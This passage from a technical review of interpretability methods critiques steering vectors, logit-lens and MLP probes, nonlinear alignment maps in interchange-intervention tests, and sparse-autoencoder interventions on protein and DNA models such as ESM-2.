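Adding a direction to a model's activations can also change what the model does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are meant to make a text model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged a layer's activations over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without any. Adding a multiple of this difference to a new prompt's activations often made the model name the right capital.

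Nadaf tested whether the answers were readable using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations at each earlier layer. The logit lens has no trainable parameters, so it cannot learn the task. A task counted as decodable if the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of inputs at some layer, and as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. Of 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, and 3 were only decodable. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

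An MLP probe with a control task recovered the answer in five of those ten cases. In one version of Gemma-2, for example, it put the first letter of a word among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% on randomly reassigned labels. Nadaf concludes that the information was present in a nonlinear form in these five cases and that none of the decoders could recover it in the other five.

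The five failures have simpler explanations. Three involve the colours of objects, where the probe scored 82% to 88% on the real labels across the six models and 88% to 99% on the control. With so few colours, a probe can get most answers into its top ten without using the vector, so this test could not have detected information about colour. Each task also had only 60 to 95 word pairs, and the probe had to generalise to new words.

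The logit lens results also have a scoring problem. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but scored the lens only on the first token. On the steered prompts for capitals, the lens still scored at most 7.8% on Llama. At the last layer, the lens repeats the model's own output calculation, so part of the gap between the steering and lens results probably comes from this difference in scoring.

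The main comparison also used decoders on prompts without steering. A function vector may specify the task, and the model may compute the answer only afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a direction can control behaviour without containing the answer, but weaker evidence that a model uses information no probe can read.

### Flexible maps make causal tests too easy

Some researchers test a hypothesis about the whole algorithm a network uses to compute its answer. Suppose the algorithm calculates an intermediate value v. To test whether the network does the same, they run it on two inputs, copy the part of the activations thought to hold v from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

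The network may not store the value v in particular neurons, so researchers first train an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activations. They exchange some coordinates of φ(h) between the two runs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, the test assumes that the network stores v in a linear subspace, but this assumption isn't needed if φ is nonlinear.

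Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on φ, one can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- Every possible output has some activation vector at each layer that would produce it.
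- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

This argument resembles the one about lossless representations in the first section. Because the activations identify the input, φ can compute any intermediate value from them and store it in its own coordinates. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ can map to an activation vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The alignment map then carries out the algorithm itself, just as a strong probe can perform the task itself.

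Experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so do not meet the fifth assumption. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

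One could reply that a genuine map should work on new data. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps did badly on test sentences whose names had not appeared in training, and they agree that generalisation should be central to these tests. Their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the general problem to an old one in philosophy, where loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones threatened to make implementing a computation trivial. They also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which maps to allow.

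Linear maps can mislead too, so allowing only these is not a full solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can exploit a neuron that plays no causal role in a model. Suppose one neuron encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on the output, while another determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Exchanging two sentences' activations along a diagonal between these neurons changes the second neuron whenever the subjects' genders differ. If the change is large enough, gender will seem to control the verb. A rotation of an ESM-2 vector has 818,560 free parameters, so training has many ways to find such a direction. These interventions therefore need the same controls as probes, such as comparisons with untrained networks and tests on unfamiliar inputs.

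### Interventions on protein and DNA models

Sparse autoencoders give researchers features that they can turn up or down inside a protein model. *InterPLM* matched features of ESM-2 to known annotations and also adjusted features for glycines that recur at regular intervals. Raising such a feature at one position made ESM-2 assign glycine a higher probability at other positions that fitted the pattern. A probe could have shown only that the pattern was readable, whereas this experiment shows that later layers respond to it and carry its effect to other residues.

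*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* changed features in the version of ESM-2 that supplies vectors to ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The predicted structure became more exposed to water, although the input sequence stayed the same. ESMFold therefore responds to information that these features carry.

Neither result shows that the models normally depend on these features. Greatly increasing a feature can produce vectors that no real protein would produce, and the model may have other ways to reach the same prediction. Changing random features by the same amount would show how specific the effect is, and switching the original features off would test whether the model needs them.

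Changing the input is easier with DNA models. Patel and colleagues inserted motifs and found that the models' predictions depended on motifs that were barely detectable from the distance between average vectors.

An erasure experiment could test whether ESM-2 uses secondary structure to predict hidden amino acids. LEACE would remove at most two of the 1,280 directions, because there are three classes. A researcher would fit it on some protein families, apply it to others, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other pairs of directions along which the vectors vary as much. A loss would still be hard to interpret, because helices favour certain amino acids, so the erased directions may also carry information about the hidden residue that has nothing to do with structure. To check for this, the researcher could attach the true DSSP labels to the erased vectors and retrain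 only the output layer. If accuracy did not recover, the erasure would have removed something besides structure.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding's three criteria combine these kinds of evidence. For part of a model to represent a property, its activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can test; the model must use that information to perform its task, which erasure can test; and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

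A representation, such as a map, can be wrong about what it represents, which distinguishes it from a mere correlation. A model's activations misrepresent a property of the input if they stand for the wrong value and the model uses that value. Editing Othello-GPT's activations produced this kind of error, because the network then predicted moves for a board that did not match the game in its input.

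For ESM-2, a researcher could shift the vector of a residue in a helix towards those of residues in strands. If the model represents secondary structure, its predictions should then favour amino acids that are common in strands, even though the sequence still belongs to a helix. Errors that occur without intervention could provide a similar test. When a probe predicts "strand" at a position that DSSP labels as a helix, either the model or the probe may be wrong. If the model's predictions at such positions also favour amino acids that are common in strands, the error is more likely to come from the model.
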